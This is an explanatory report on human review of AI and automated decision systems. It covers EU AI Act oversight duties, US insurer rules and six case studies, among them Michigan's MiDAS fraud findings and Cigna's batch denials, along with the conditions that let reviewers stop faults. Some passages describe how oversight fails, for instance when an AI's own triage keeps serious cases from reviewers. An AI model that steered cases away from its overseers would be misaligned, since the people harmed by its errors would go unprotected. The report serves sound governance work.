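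According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, draft guidelines from the European Commission say that a system intended for a high-risk purpose remains high-risk under the AI Act even if people are involved. This legal category includes AI for assessing creditworthiness, recruiting staff and pricing health insurance. Adding a reviewer is one of the conditions for using such a system lawfully, so it can't also exempt the system from the rules.

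### Article 14, step by step

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official copy of the text as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build the measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

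The provider must enable the people who oversee the system to do five things, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 adds a duty on the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

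The list is strong because it includes stop power, the authority and practical means to block a decision or halt a system. An employee who can see a fault but can't act on it would not meet the standard. But Article 14 mainly covers what people must be able to do, and people who are able to catch a mistake may still miss it. The physicians in the heart-sound study were free to report the AI's decline, but most did not notice it.

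Article 14 doesn't require a review body, a panel or outside members. Outside one special case, a single overseer is enough.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act sets a special rule for remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. A deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as a face scan that unlocks a phone.

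The text gives no reason for requiring two people. Because both must confirm the match, the rule works like the earlier one in which either of two reviewers may flag a decision, which catches more errors than one reviewer but also raises more false alarms. The rule therefore has a use beyond guarding against bad motives. That would be its only use if the two were voting, since two people who disagree can't form a majority.

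Article 14 doesn't define "separately", and how much the second person adds in practice depends on how that word is interpreted. It could mean that neither person knows the other's answer, or only that each fills in their own form, perhaps after seeing a colleague's approval and the system's similarity score. The looser reading would allow far more shared errors.

EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A police force can't waive it on its own authority. Still, police and border agencies are likely to be among the main users of remote identification, and their mistakes can lead to an arrest. A second check could cause a harmful delay in an emergency, which is an argument for a narrow exception but hardly for exempting routine searches. In Britain, where the AI Act doesn't apply, two people already assess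 each potential match in police searches, so two checks are practical in ordinary police work, though the two people may not make their assessments separately.

### Later dates

None of Article 14's duties apply yet. Those for systems such as credit scoring, recruitment and biometrics were due to start on 2 August 2026. A week earlier, on 27 July, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force and postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

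| Type of high-risk system | Examples | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses (Annex III) | Credit, recruitment, education, biometrics, policing, migration | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under EU safety law, or their safety components (Annex I) | Medical devices, toys, lifts | 2 August 2028 |

The two-person rule belongs to the first group. An AI that reads mammograms would normally be a medical device, so it would belong to the second group.

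The delay gives more time to standards bodies and national authorities, which were both behind schedule. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards aren't ready. But a system already on the market by its new date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that installs face recognition in November 2027 and never redesigns it might therefore never have to follow the two-person rule. Public authorities come under a separate provision, and according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, it is unclear whether the postponement affects their dates.

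### Doctors who must review refusals

Some American states have written narrower rules for health insurers. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in mid-2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review a refusal based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and can't rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, which would include an AI. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, reserves decisions about medical necessity for physicians and other qualified health professionals, and bars AI tools from denying, delaying or changing care on that ground.

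These laws are clearer than Article 14 about who must review and when. The reviewer must have medical training, and the review must happen before the patient loses anything. The laws also cover wrong refusals that nobody appeals. But they require only one reviewer and set no minimum time for each case, so a doctor could have to review 60 refusals an hour. It would be difficult to prove that such a doctor relied "solely" on the AI, since reading one line of the patient's file might count as using another source.

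Rules elsewhere are worded even more loosely. Green's survey of policies includes a Washington State law that lets public agencies use facial recognition in high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review", and a Canadian directive that requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system.

### Why no law sets a catch rate

These laws use words such as "effective", "meaningful", "competence" and "independent" without setting a number for them, so an organisation could comply with any of the laws whether its reviewers catch 90% of wrong decisions or 10%. The laws also don't specify whether reviewers should judge a case before they see the AI's answer, or how to find the errors that reviewers miss.

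A required catch rate would be easy to cheat. If the law required 60%, reviewers could meet it by objecting to 60% of all decisions at random. In the running example, they would flag 120 of the 200 wrong decisions but also 5,880 of the 9,800 correct ones, so the law would need to limit false alarms too. An organisation could also raise its catch rate by testing reviewers with seeded errors that are too easy. A rate that is reasonable for payslips, where the reviewer can look up the answer, would be too high for early cancers that hardly show on a scan.

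These are good reasons not to put one number into a law that covers everything from exams to border control, but weaker reasons not to measure at all. A regulator could require each organisation to test its reviewers with realistic cases and publish both rates, along with how it chose the errors. Patients, applicants and courts could then judge whether the review was effective. This would work best for decisions with a clear right answer.

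## What have real review procedures caught and missed?

Reviewers in real organisations have corrected many individual decisions without finding what caused the errors. In the six cases described here, the people who found the underlying fault were mostly analysts, lawyers, journalists and others who could compare many decisions or see the organisation's records. Some of the systems matched records or images by fixed rules and wouldn't count as AI under a strict definition. Their reviewers were still in much the same position as reviewers of AI, because they had a case, an output and some power to object.

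### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began giving workers at its child-welfare hotline a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports of abuse or neglect. These workers decide which reports a social worker should investigate. The score comes from models that use welfare, criminal justice and health records to predict whether the authorities will remove a child from home and whether someone will report the child again. Some scores were wrong because a glitch made database queries return zeros where the records held real values. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the glitch to study whether workers could tell a wrong score from a right one. They analysed 11,802 reports on which the workers had a real choice.

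The workers saw the score, but not its inputs or any explanation. They also had the call and direct access to the county's records, which still held the correct information. They could disregard the score in most cases, but if the score for removal from home was 18 or more, the system marked the report as a mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

Workers compensated best when the score was too low. Among reports shown with scores of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation if the correct score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. The social workers who then visited the families opened a case in more than half of the investigations where the correct score was higher and in 15% of the others, which suggests that the call workers had picked the right reports to investigate. Reports that should have carried the mandatory mark were about equally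 likely to be investigated whatever score the workers saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

The results for scores that were too high are weaker. Where the glitch had wrongly marked a report as mandatory, workers closed 43% without an investigation, compared with 34% of all reports that carried the mark. If each wrong mark counts as an AI error, the catch rate was 43% and the false-alarm rate slightly under 34%, so the workers did only modestly better than if they had overridden marks at random. That reading is a little harsh, because overriding a correct score can be the right decision. The county expected workers to weigh information the model didn't have, such as what the caller had said.

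Nobody on the hotline seems to have identified the glitch. Someone discovered it some time after the launch, but De-Arteaga and colleagues don't say who. They suggest that workers might have noticed it if their screens had displayed the model's inputs, but also that workers might have trusted those inputs and stopped looking at the records. Until it was discovered, the glitch affected live decisions, and 57% of the reports wrongly marked mandatory led to an investigation. Some of those families would have been investigated anyway, since workers sent about 45% of all reports for investigation.

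This is the most encouraging of the six cases for human review, and it comes from real work rather than a laboratory. But these workers learned the job before they had scores from the tool, and De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people who start after the tool arrives would do as well.

### Amsterdam tests its own model

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications an investigator should examine, a choice city staff had previously made. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model calculated a risk score from 15 facts about the applicant, which didn't include gender or ethnic background, and flagged everyone who scored above 0.56. Investigators could ask flagged applicants for bank statements, summon them to a meeting or visit their homes, but a flag didn't mean a refusal.

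Two groups outside the development team saw the plans before the pilot, but their responses did not stop it. One was the Participatieraad, a citizens' council that represents benefit recipients. The council reportedly opposed the model, although Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits it with "valuable input" on the design. Both accounts may be right, since people can give useful comments on a system they oppose. The other group was the city's informal advisers. *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* (Braun, Geiger and Guo, 2025) reports that one of them, the digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart, was astonished to learn in February 2023 that the city meant to score every applicant.

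The city's own analysts saw something that the council and the advisers could not have seen in a plan, namely results broken down by group. They ran the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. For people with and without Dutch nationality, the first version produced these figures:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
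|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the last. Amsterdam chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then reweighted past cases in the training data until Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same share of wrong flags. In the official algorithm register, the city said that the model treated groups more equally than staff did on almost every sensitive characteristic, and that it was better than a staff member at judging which applications deserved investigation.

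The pilot, from June to August 2023, contradicted both claims. Women were now 22% more likely than men to receive a wrong flag, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the original bias. The number of investigations rose, although the city had wanted it to fall, and investigators were hardly more likely to find a real problem than before. Lighthouse Reports thinks there were too many flags because the threshold was too low, and that the city could easily have raised it, but has no simple explanation for the reversed bias. In late November 2023 the city announced it was shelving the pilot.

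The city's tests were therefore mainly responsible for catching the bias. Lighthouse Reports did not discover the bias but later checked the results, using totals the city calculated for it. Some harm had already occurred, though on a small scale, since for three months people who had done nothing wrong had faced real investigations.

The pilot also had a design flaw. The model completely replaced the staff's selection, so the city could no longer tell how staff would have treated the same applicants. The city could have kept a comparison by leaving a random share of applications with staff.

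### An ethics committee in the West Midlands

West Midlands Police, one of England's larger forces, takes its data projects to an independent ethics committee. Members mostly see what the developers bring them. In 2019, the force's data laboratory presented a model for managing known offenders, according to minutes from the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner (2019), the elected official who oversees the force. At a July 2020 meeting, a member of the laboratory presented another model, meant to test whether reports of tension in a community can predict violence there (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, 2020).

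The committee can advise but can't block a project. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner says in a more recent report that the commissioner and the chief constable always give the committee's advice "due consideration" when making "their own independent decisions".

The best-known model to come before the committee belonged to the National Data Analytics Solution, a project that builds predictive tools for police forces and has staff from West Midlands Police. A personal blog, *Report on Data Analytics Initiatives in West Midlands Police (WMP)*, says the model was meant to identify people likely to commit their first offence of serious violence within the next 24 months, and lists its development as paused. The press reported in 2020 that the model had a coding flaw. It is much less clear who found the flaw than in the other cases, and this evidence does not support crediting the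 committee.

It would be surprising if the committee had found the flaw, because people who listen to a presentation can't spot a faulty line of code. They can ask how well the model predicts cases it hasn't seen, and withhold their support until someone has checked. The committee may have felt it lacked the expertise to ask such questions, since in July 2020 it was about to interview candidates for a new seat for a data analytics specialist. The flaw probably harmed nobody, whoever found it, because the model was still in development.

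### 215 appeals about one cartoon

Meta keeps banks of images that its human reviewers have judged to break its rules. When someone posts a copy on Facebook or Instagram, a matching system can remove it automatically. Human reviewers wrongly judged that a cartoon of police violence in Colombia broke the rules, and Meta added it to one of these banks. The system then removed the cartoon wherever it appeared.

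Users appealed against 215 of these removals and won 98% of the time, according to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). Reviewers saw individual posts and could restore them, but the cartoon stayed in the bank, so the system kept removing other copies.

Unlike the Medicare appeals, these all concerned the same picture, so they were good evidence about the removals that nobody had challenged. Even five successful appeals should have been enough to make someone look at the bank. If the cartoon had really broken the rules, and reviewers wrongly restored such posts 10% of the time, five restorations in a row would happen by chance about once in 100,000 tries:

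$$0.1^5 = 0.00001$$

The fault ended when the Oversight Board, Meta's external review body, selected one user's case. Meta then looked at the post again, decided that it was permitted and restored it, along with other copies. Meta recognised the mistake itself, but only because the Board had asked about the post. The Board also connected the successful appeals to the bank, which turned one user's complaint into a finding about the system.

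People had already lost posts that criticised the police, which was a clear harm. The Board recommended that Meta set time limits for removing wrongly banned images from the bank once someone has flagged them for review. Meta's response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, describes early tests of a "hygiene sweep" that uses appeals to look for patterns behind false positives. This is the right kind of remedy because it passes what appeal reviewers learn to people who can change the bank, but Meta should have had it in place before the 215th appeal.

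### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to find fraud in benefit claims. The system compared what claimants and their employers had reported, and treated a mismatch as a sign of fraud. In many cases it then made the fraud finding and set the penalty without any employee looking at the file. The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest, according to Michigan Public (2015). Government Technology reports that some of the cases dated back to 2007, so people could face accusations about benefits they had received years earlier.

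In other cases employees had some involvement, though the agency hasn't described what they saw or how much they did. This gives a rare chance to compare error rates with and without people in a real system. The state later reviewed both kinds of case:

| | Findings reviewed | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | 22,427 | 93% |
| Some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |

The first row comes from a Guardian report that the AI Incident Database reproduces, and the second from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The second figure is interim and covers about half of the roughly 28,000 cases in which staff had taken part.

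It is tempting to conclude that staff halved the error rate. Suppose, though, that staff had received the same mix of cases as the automated process, in which 93 of every 100 accusations were wrong, and that they let every correct accusation stand. To bring the share of wrong findings down to 47.5%, their catch rate $c$ would have to satisfy

$$\frac{93(1-c)}{93(1-c) + 7} = 0.475$$

which gives a catch rate of about 93%. That would be far better than anything in the experiments. It would also mean that staff had thrown out around 180,000 false accusations to arrive at the 28,000 findings they left in place. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) puts the number of fraud cases that the system flagged in the whole period at 53,633. It is much more likely that staff handled different cases to begin with, so the gap between 93% and 47.5% can't tell us how many errors they caught.

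In 72% of the 6,872 cases it reversed, the agency's reason was that it had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits. Averaging spreads this to $500 a week, so the person seems to have worked while claiming. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. An employee who checked such a case against the agency's own rules would have approved the finding, because the rule itself was wrong.

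Another 22.5% of the reversals rested on information that the agency received only after its decision or got by contacting the claimant during the review. A reviewer working only from the file would have missed those too, although a phone call might have helped. Only 5% of the reversals, about 340 cases, concerned people who had not been overpaid, a mistake that a careful reader of the file might have caught. Most of the staff's errors therefore didn't come from inattention, and a second employee with the same file and rules would probably have repeated them.

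People outside the agency drew attention to the problem. In July 2015 Michigan Public interviewed a law professor named Gray, who had noticed a jump in fraud cases at about the time the new system arrived. The agency had established more than 26,000 cases in 2014, over five times its yearly average. Anyone at the agency could have seen the increase in the monthly totals, though not in any individual file. The agency stopped the fully automated findings in August 2015. Federal officials, including the Michigan congressman Sander Levin, also raised concerns, and the state's review of the automated cases then produced the 93% figure.

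By then people had lost benefits and paid penalties. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) describes a $20 million settlement that claimants waited almost nine years for, and says about 40,000 people were wrongly accused. That number looks too high, because the agency says its whole review covered about 40,000 people and upheld many of the findings. The two rows of the table add up to roughly 27,700 wrong findings, but about half of the staff-assisted cases were still unreviewed in May 2017. Bridge Michigan later reported that the state had awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS.

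### Denials in batches at Cigna

Cigna, a large American health insurer, has a procedure called PxDx for claims that arrive after a patient has had a test or treatment. Software compares the code for the test or treatment with the code for the patient's diagnosis. If the pair isn't on Cigna's list, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna to review claims, who decides whether to deny payment.

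The news organisation ProPublica, which investigated the system with The Capitol Forum, reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The reviews took about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor described the work as "click and submit" and said 50 claims took ten seconds. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Every month, Cigna sent its medical directors a spreadsheet showing how many PxDx cases each had handled.

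The company disputes this account. In July 2023 Cigna (2023) complained of "media misrepresentations", and in an undated list of facts, Cigna makes several points in its defence:

- PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures.
- Cigna pays 94% of the claims automatically.
- The software matches codes and doesn't involve algorithms, AI or machine learning.
- Nobody goes without care, because the patient has already had the treatment, and doctors in Cigna's network shouldn't bill patients for a denied claim.

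The software does follow an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word, though Cigna is probably right that it isn't AI. The complaint is about what happened to the other claims, so the 94% figure doesn't resolve it.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to about what the doctors reviewed. ProPublica's sources say that the doctors never opened the patient's file. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court document in which the patients and the company each set out their case, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says that the medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim" before approving a denial. This list doesn't include the patient's medical records. A doctor with only these items could confirm that the codes didn't match, which the software had already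 established, but would have little basis for deciding whether the patient had needed the test.

One patient's experience shows the kind of mistake that could get through. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain, and his doctor ordered a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A Cigna doctor refused to cover the test. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records contained no earlier finding of the deficiency, which the test was meant to detect. Both doctors had the authority to approve the claim. Seven months after the test, a doctor from a company independent of Cigna read the medical record and decided that the test had been necessary.

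ProPublica quotes an internal Cigna estimate that 5% of people would appeal. At that rate, about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would stand unless the doctors who sent the claims corrected and resubmitted them.

ProPublica's figures measure the speed of the reviews, though, not their accuracy. A denial can be correct even if nobody read the file, and the former executive who developed the system told ProPublica that it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny. Finding out how many denials were wrong would require checking a random sample of them against the medical records. But if the documents are right, the reporting shows that the doctors' review could hardly have caught many wrong denials, however many there were.

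The courts haven't decided the matter either. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed one of the patients' three claims and let parts of the other two proceed, without ruling on whether they were true. Those two allege that Cigna breached its duties to its members and engaged in unfair competition. On 30 October 2026 the patients asked the court to let them represent a class of three million people, according to Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026). Both sides proposed in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that Cigna respond by January 2027. An earlier order sets the trial for November 2027.

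### Who found what

Reviewers of individual cases worked in at least four of these systems, and none of them is known to have identified the systematic fault:

| Case | What an objection could change | Who identified the fault | Had harm begun? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny | One report | Not public, but apparently not the call workers | Probably |
| Amsterdam | The whole project, if the city agreed | The city, from results by group | Yes, for three months |
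| West Midlands | Nothing directly, since the advice isn't binding | Unclear | Probably not |
| Meta | One post on appeal, or the bank once the Board took a case | Meta, after the Board's selection | Yes |
| MiDAS | One finding, where staff were involved at all | A law professor and federal officials, then the state's review | Yes, for almost two years |
| Cigna | One claim | Former employees and journalists, though Cigna disputes it | Patients received bills, but the number of wrong denials is unknown |

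The Allegheny workers did their jobs fairly well, and the people who decided Meta's appeals did theirs very well. The faults continued because each objection changed only one case. To end them, someone would have had to count the objections and ask why there were so many. In Michigan, counting the fraud findings would have been enough, even before anyone had checked one.

Three of the cases involve a review body, and only the Oversight Board clearly contributed to finding a fault. The appeal reviewers had already reached the right answer about the cartoon about 211 times. The Board's advantage over them was that it could demand an explanation from the company and looked at the bank as well as the post. Amsterdam's council seems to have opposed the model on broader grounds, and the bias that helped to end the project didn't exist in that form until the pilot. The project's failure is weak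 evidence that the council can spot faults, because a body that opposes a project from the start will seem right whenever the project fails. Boards like these, whose powers vary widely, may still be useful for deciding whether a system should exist at all.

Developers and agencies found faults when they compared outcomes between groups or reviewed old decisions. Amsterdam did this before committing to the model, while Michigan did it after the damage was done. Journalists and lawyers had less access, but they had a reason to look, and in Cigna's case they had internal documents and former employees willing to talk. The courts came last and have so far found little. The patients' claims against Cigna are undecided, and the money in Michigan came from a settlement.

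The two systems that did little or no harm were still in development or in a short pilot when someone noticed the problems, and that timing may have mattered more than who the reviewers were. Amsterdam had set up its pilot as a test with measures of success and an end date, so a bad result led naturally to a decision about whether to continue. Michigan's system was already in use, and there was no similar point at which someone had to make that decision.

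### The faults nobody noticed

These six cases can't show how often review works, because they were included only after someone found or alleged a fault and wrote about it. A system whose faults nobody has noticed wouldn't be included, however much harm it does. According to Lighthouse Reports, Rotterdam said it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French social security agency CNAF confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias. An organisation that doesn't look for unequal treatment will have none to report, so it may appear to have a better system than Amsterdam, which looked and published its results.

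Successful reviews are missing from the public record too. If an employee spots a bad threshold and a colleague corrects it the next day, the organisation has little reason to announce it. De-Arteaga and colleagues write that glitches like the one in Allegheny County are not uncommon, but that few organisations are willing to be open about them.

This also distorts estimates of who finds faults. Suppose that 100 systems each have a serious fault. The organisations find 40 of them internally and make four public, journalists and lawyers find another ten and make all of them public, and nobody finds the remaining 50. Outsiders found 20% of the detected faults, but a reader of the public record would think they had found 71%, because they found ten of the 14 faults made public. This effect may partly explain why journalists and lawyers are so prominent in the Michigan and Cigna cases. The real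 numbers of faults that organisations catch internally and faults that nobody notices are unknown.

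## What lets reviewers stop a fault before it does harm?

Reviewers can stop a fault only if they notice it, decide what to do and halt the decision before the harm becomes irreversible. They need evidence from outside the AI, enough time for each case, the authority to stop a decision and no reason to fear using that authority. To end a systematic fault, someone must also use the cases reviewers catch to fix its cause. Experiments support only some of these conditions.

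### The time available

If $t_{\text{harm}}$ is the time from the AI's decision until nobody can undo the harm, review works only when

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{halt}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

The time to notice includes any wait in a queue, and the time to halt runs until the order takes effect.

Suppose an honest claimant needs a benefit advance by Friday to pay her rent, and a model flags her request on Monday. Like DWP, the agency holds the payment until an employee has decided. If the request waits a day in the queue, the employee takes 20 minutes to approve it and the bank takes two hours to pay, she has the money on Tuesday. If the wait grows to five days, the employee still approves the request, but only after the rent is due. If the model rates a fraudulent request as safe, the agency pays it before anyone looks, unless it picks that request for a random check.

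An arrest is harder to undo, because nobody can give back a night in a cell. If a face search returns a match at 10 a.m. and officers plan the arrest for 2 p.m., an investigator may have time to check whether the man was at work during the crime. If a live camera picks out a passer-by, officers may have two minutes before she disappears into a station, which is long enough to compare two faces but not to check an alibi. The police could still limit what officers may do after such a match, for example to asking a few questions.

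Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a similar rule for software security. When there is less time than a competent person needs, nobody can properly approve each action. The organisation then has to limit the system in advance to reversible actions, or not automate the work. One of Ghanem's examples is an automatically expiring block on a suspicious connection. A benefits agency could do the same with suspended payments, so that a suspension lapses after three days unless an employee confirms it. Delays in review would then cost the agency money rather than leave honest claimants without their payments.

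Harm from a systematic fault accumulates until someone changes the system. If an AI makes 200 wrong decisions every working day, a board that meets twice a year could let about 26,000 through between meetings.

### Four conditions for one reviewer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold:

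- **Causal power:** the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A dead stop button doesn't count, nor does an objection that the organisation ignores by default.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose an action that reduces it.
- **Self-control:** the person can choose an action and follow through. Someone who is badly short of sleep may fail this condition, as may someone whose job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
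- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone's interests. A racist who oversees university admissions could meet the other three conditions and use them to do harm.

The list helps explain why a particular review failed. Physicians in the heart-sound study could reject any answer and presumably wanted to be right, but most didn't know the AI had got worse, so they lacked epistemic access. An officer who doubts a match but can't delay the arrest lacks causal power, and training her to compare faces wouldn't give her any.

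Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is enough in their definition, because someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone reviewing admissions advice may only need to be able to disregard it. The definition also applies to one person at a time. An employee who can release a payment may have no way to see that the model treats age groups unequally, and an analyst who sees the inequality doesn't decide claims. Neither is effective against that fault alone, but they might be together.

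### Passing a problem to someone who can fix it

The framework by Gaube and colleagues, which came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, deals with this division of work. In each of its layers, people monitor the system, assess the risk, decide and intervene, then monitor again to see what changed. To monitor well, they must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they must be able to act, and the action must be feasible in the circumstances.

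When people in one layer find a risk they can't deal with, they flag it to another layer. In the framework's hospital example, the radiologist who corrects one report also passes on the pattern of errors. After a clinical safety officer reviews the pattern, the clinical lead may suspend the AI for the affected conditions and report the problem to the supplier.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, listing everyone's responsibilities exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. The template can therefore reveal gaps in a plan, but the exercise didn't measure whether reviewers who use it catch more errors.

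### What the reviewer looks at

The first practical condition is independent evidence. An organisation can check for it by taking some completed reviews and asking what the reviewer consulted that could have contradicted the AI. If the reviewer consulted only the AI's own summary, the review added little. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw an AI that wrote software. They felt confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. In a benefits office, a generic check might be whether every box on the form is filled in. Comparing the declared income with the payslip is more likely to reveal an error.

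### Staffing 10,000 decisions a day

Suppose the AI in the running example makes its 10,000 decisions every day, and each review takes five minutes. With seven hours of reviewing per person, the organisation needs

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 5}{7 \times 60} \approx 119$$

reviewers at work. If a fifth of the staff are on leave, ill or in training at any time, it has to employ about 149. Reviewers who flag 60% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the right ones also produce 1,100 flags a day. If each flag takes 15 minutes to resolve, that occupies another 39 people.

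Each reviewer sees 84 cases a day, of which fewer than two are wrong. On average, the reviewer catches one error and raises eight false alarms.

Managers may be tempted to hire 34 people instead of 119, which would leave about 86 seconds for each case. A 2026 commentary published by Mondaq argues that a reviewer who must clear several hundred items a day is in a very different position from one with time to disagree, even if both can formally reject the AI's answer.

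*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 exam answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every grade and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical mistakes, concentrating on borderline grades or choosing answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade. The last approach may keep people motivated, but it would leave the difficult answers unchecked. The workshops recorded how the experts felt about the task, so they don't show which approach catches the most errors.

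### Stop power and the price of an objection

A reviewer needs a reliable way to halt the system and a fallback to use afterwards. If halting a benefits system means nobody gets paid, an official will hesitate even with clear evidence of a fault. The official can act sooner if the agency has kept the previous model or a manual procedure ready. Ghanem suggests holding drills and measuring how long the halt takes. A drill might reveal that only one person can switch the system off and that this person is unavailable.

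Reviewers may also hesitate to object if objections count against them. Suppose the reviewer who flags 11% of cases has to do 15 minutes of extra paperwork for each flag. The average case now takes 6.65 minutes instead of five, so the reviewer finishes about 63 a day, while a colleague who approves everything finishes 84 and looks more productive. Sterz and colleagues warn that people may leave a bad output in place if overriding it means filing a report. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an override not harm a reviewer's career when the organisation measures how much work people get through.

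An organization can remedy this by giving reviewers credit for the time that objections take. It can also ask for written reasons for a random selection of both approvals and objections, so that neither is the easy option. Removing every consequence for objecting would be a mistake, because some people object carelessly. Sterz and colleagues mention that badly designed jobs can even lead people to override a system to feel needed.

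### From one catch to a repair

Suppose 12 of the 120 errors that reviewers catch each day have the same cause, such as software that misreads one employer's payslips. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors with this cause, the software makes about 20 a day. Repairing it would prevent all 20, while correcting only the 12 that were caught leaves the other eight people with wrong decisions and allows the same errors to happen again the next day.

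The repair depends on someone seeing the 12 cases together. Reviewers have to record why they objected, and a named person who can get the system changed has to read the totals. Meta had no such process when it restored copies of the police cartoon one at a time. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends that organisations track how often problems recur after people complain, which would also show whether a repair worked.

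*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that when AI companies review research done by AI, they record how severe each defect is and whether someone found it during review, after review but before use, or after use. An insurer or benefits agency could keep the same record for its AI decisions. If most of the serious errors turn up after the decisions have taken effect, review is too late or too weak, even if it catches many minor errors.

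### Five ways to limit the harm

An organisation that can't afford 119 reviewers can still limit the harm from the AI's errors. The table uses a hypothetical case in which the AI makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 200 of them wrong. In this case, reviewers catch 60% of the errors they see, and a second check of each flagged decision is always correct. A tenth of the decisions are high-stakes, with the same error rate as the rest.

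| Arrangement | Reviewers at work | Wrong AI decisions that take effect each day |
|---|---|---|
| Full review | 119 | 80 |
| Review of high-stakes decisions only | 12 | 188 |
| Delayed effect, with a right to object | Depends on the objections | 180, if a tenth of those affected object successfully |
| Trial running without consequences | Enough to check a sample | 0 |
| Release to 1% of cases, without case review | Enough to check a sample | 2 |

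Reviewing only high-stakes decisions lets most errors through, but it stops some of the worst ones. It also allows more time for each case, so 24 reviewers could spend ten minutes on every high-stakes decision. Choosing the cases is hard. Sorting them by the sum of money involved is easy, but refusing a small sum can be serious for someone with no savings. Yorke observes that oversight depends on which outputs reach the reviewers as well as on the reviewers' competence. If the AI under review also decides which cases are serious, its mistakes will keep some serious cases from reaching the reviewers.

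A delay before a decision takes effect makes $t_{\text{harm}}$ longer. It works best when the existing situation is tolerable, as when someone keeps receiving a benefit while challenging a decision to end it. For a first payment or urgent treatment, the delay itself is harmful. A delay also helps only if someone uses it to challenge the decision, and in Medicare Advantage only about one refusal in nine led to an appeal.

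In a trial run, the AI produces answers but staff go on deciding cases as before. Reviewers can compare the two sets of decisions without exposing anyone to the AI's mistakes. But a trial run can't show how people will behave once the AI's answers count. Staff may start to defer to the AI, and people who commit fraud may learn what it misses. Amsterdam found problems in its live pilot that had not appeared in earlier tests, where the AI's answers had no consequences.

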